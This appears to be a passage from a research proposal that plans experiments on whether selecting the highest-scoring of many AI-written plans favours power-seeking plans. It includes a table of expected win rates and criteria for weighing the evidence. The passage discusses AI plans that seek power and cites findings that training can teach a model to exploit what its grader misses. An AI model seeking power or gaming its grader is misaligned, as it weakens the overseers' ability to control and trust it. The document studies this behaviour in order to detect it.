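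The next part would test selection. For each request, a proposer that hasn't seen the extra steps would write 1,000 plans. Raters would read a random sample to estimate the proposer's own rate of power-seeking plans. The researchers would then draw sets of 1, 10 and 100 plans, keep the highest-scoring plan from each set, and have raters judge the plans they kept.

If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is power-seeking, power-seeking plans should win about as often as the proposer writes them, no matter how many plans the researchers draw. The table shows how often they would win if 5% of the proposer's plans were power-seeking, scores followed a bell curve, and power-seeking plans scored half a standard deviation higher or lower than the others on average.

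| Average score of power-seeking plans | 1 plan | 10 plans | 100 plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| The same | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Lower | 5% | 2% | 1% |

With 400 requests and one winner for each, a measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 10%. Measuring a much rarer kind of plan would take more requests.

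The thesis would gain support if, under most criteria, the step that gains power raised scores more than the newsletter did, and if power-seeking plans won more often as the number of proposals grew. It would lose support if the step did no better than the newsletter once the evaluator counted the step's drawbacks, or if, under most criteria, power-seeking plans won no more often as the number of proposals grew.

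Other results would help locate the cause. If evaluators favored power only when scoring plans on their chance of success, the problem would be a forecast that many requests share, and the counting argument would explain little. If evaluators preferred a step that gains power to equally useful testing, they would have a bias that better training might remove. If evaluators favored power but the winning plans rarely gained it, the proposer probably wasn't writing many plans that did. That scarcity might not last if developers trained the proposer on the evaluator's scores, because the MONA experiments found that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit what its grader misses.

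The researchers could then change one part at a time. They could hide the proposer's reasons from the evaluator, give the proposer a record of earlier winners, or add a veto. They should also give the same requests to a single agent running on the same model. A pipeline that picks power-seeking plans 10% of the time would still be an improvement if the single agent picked them 20% of the time.
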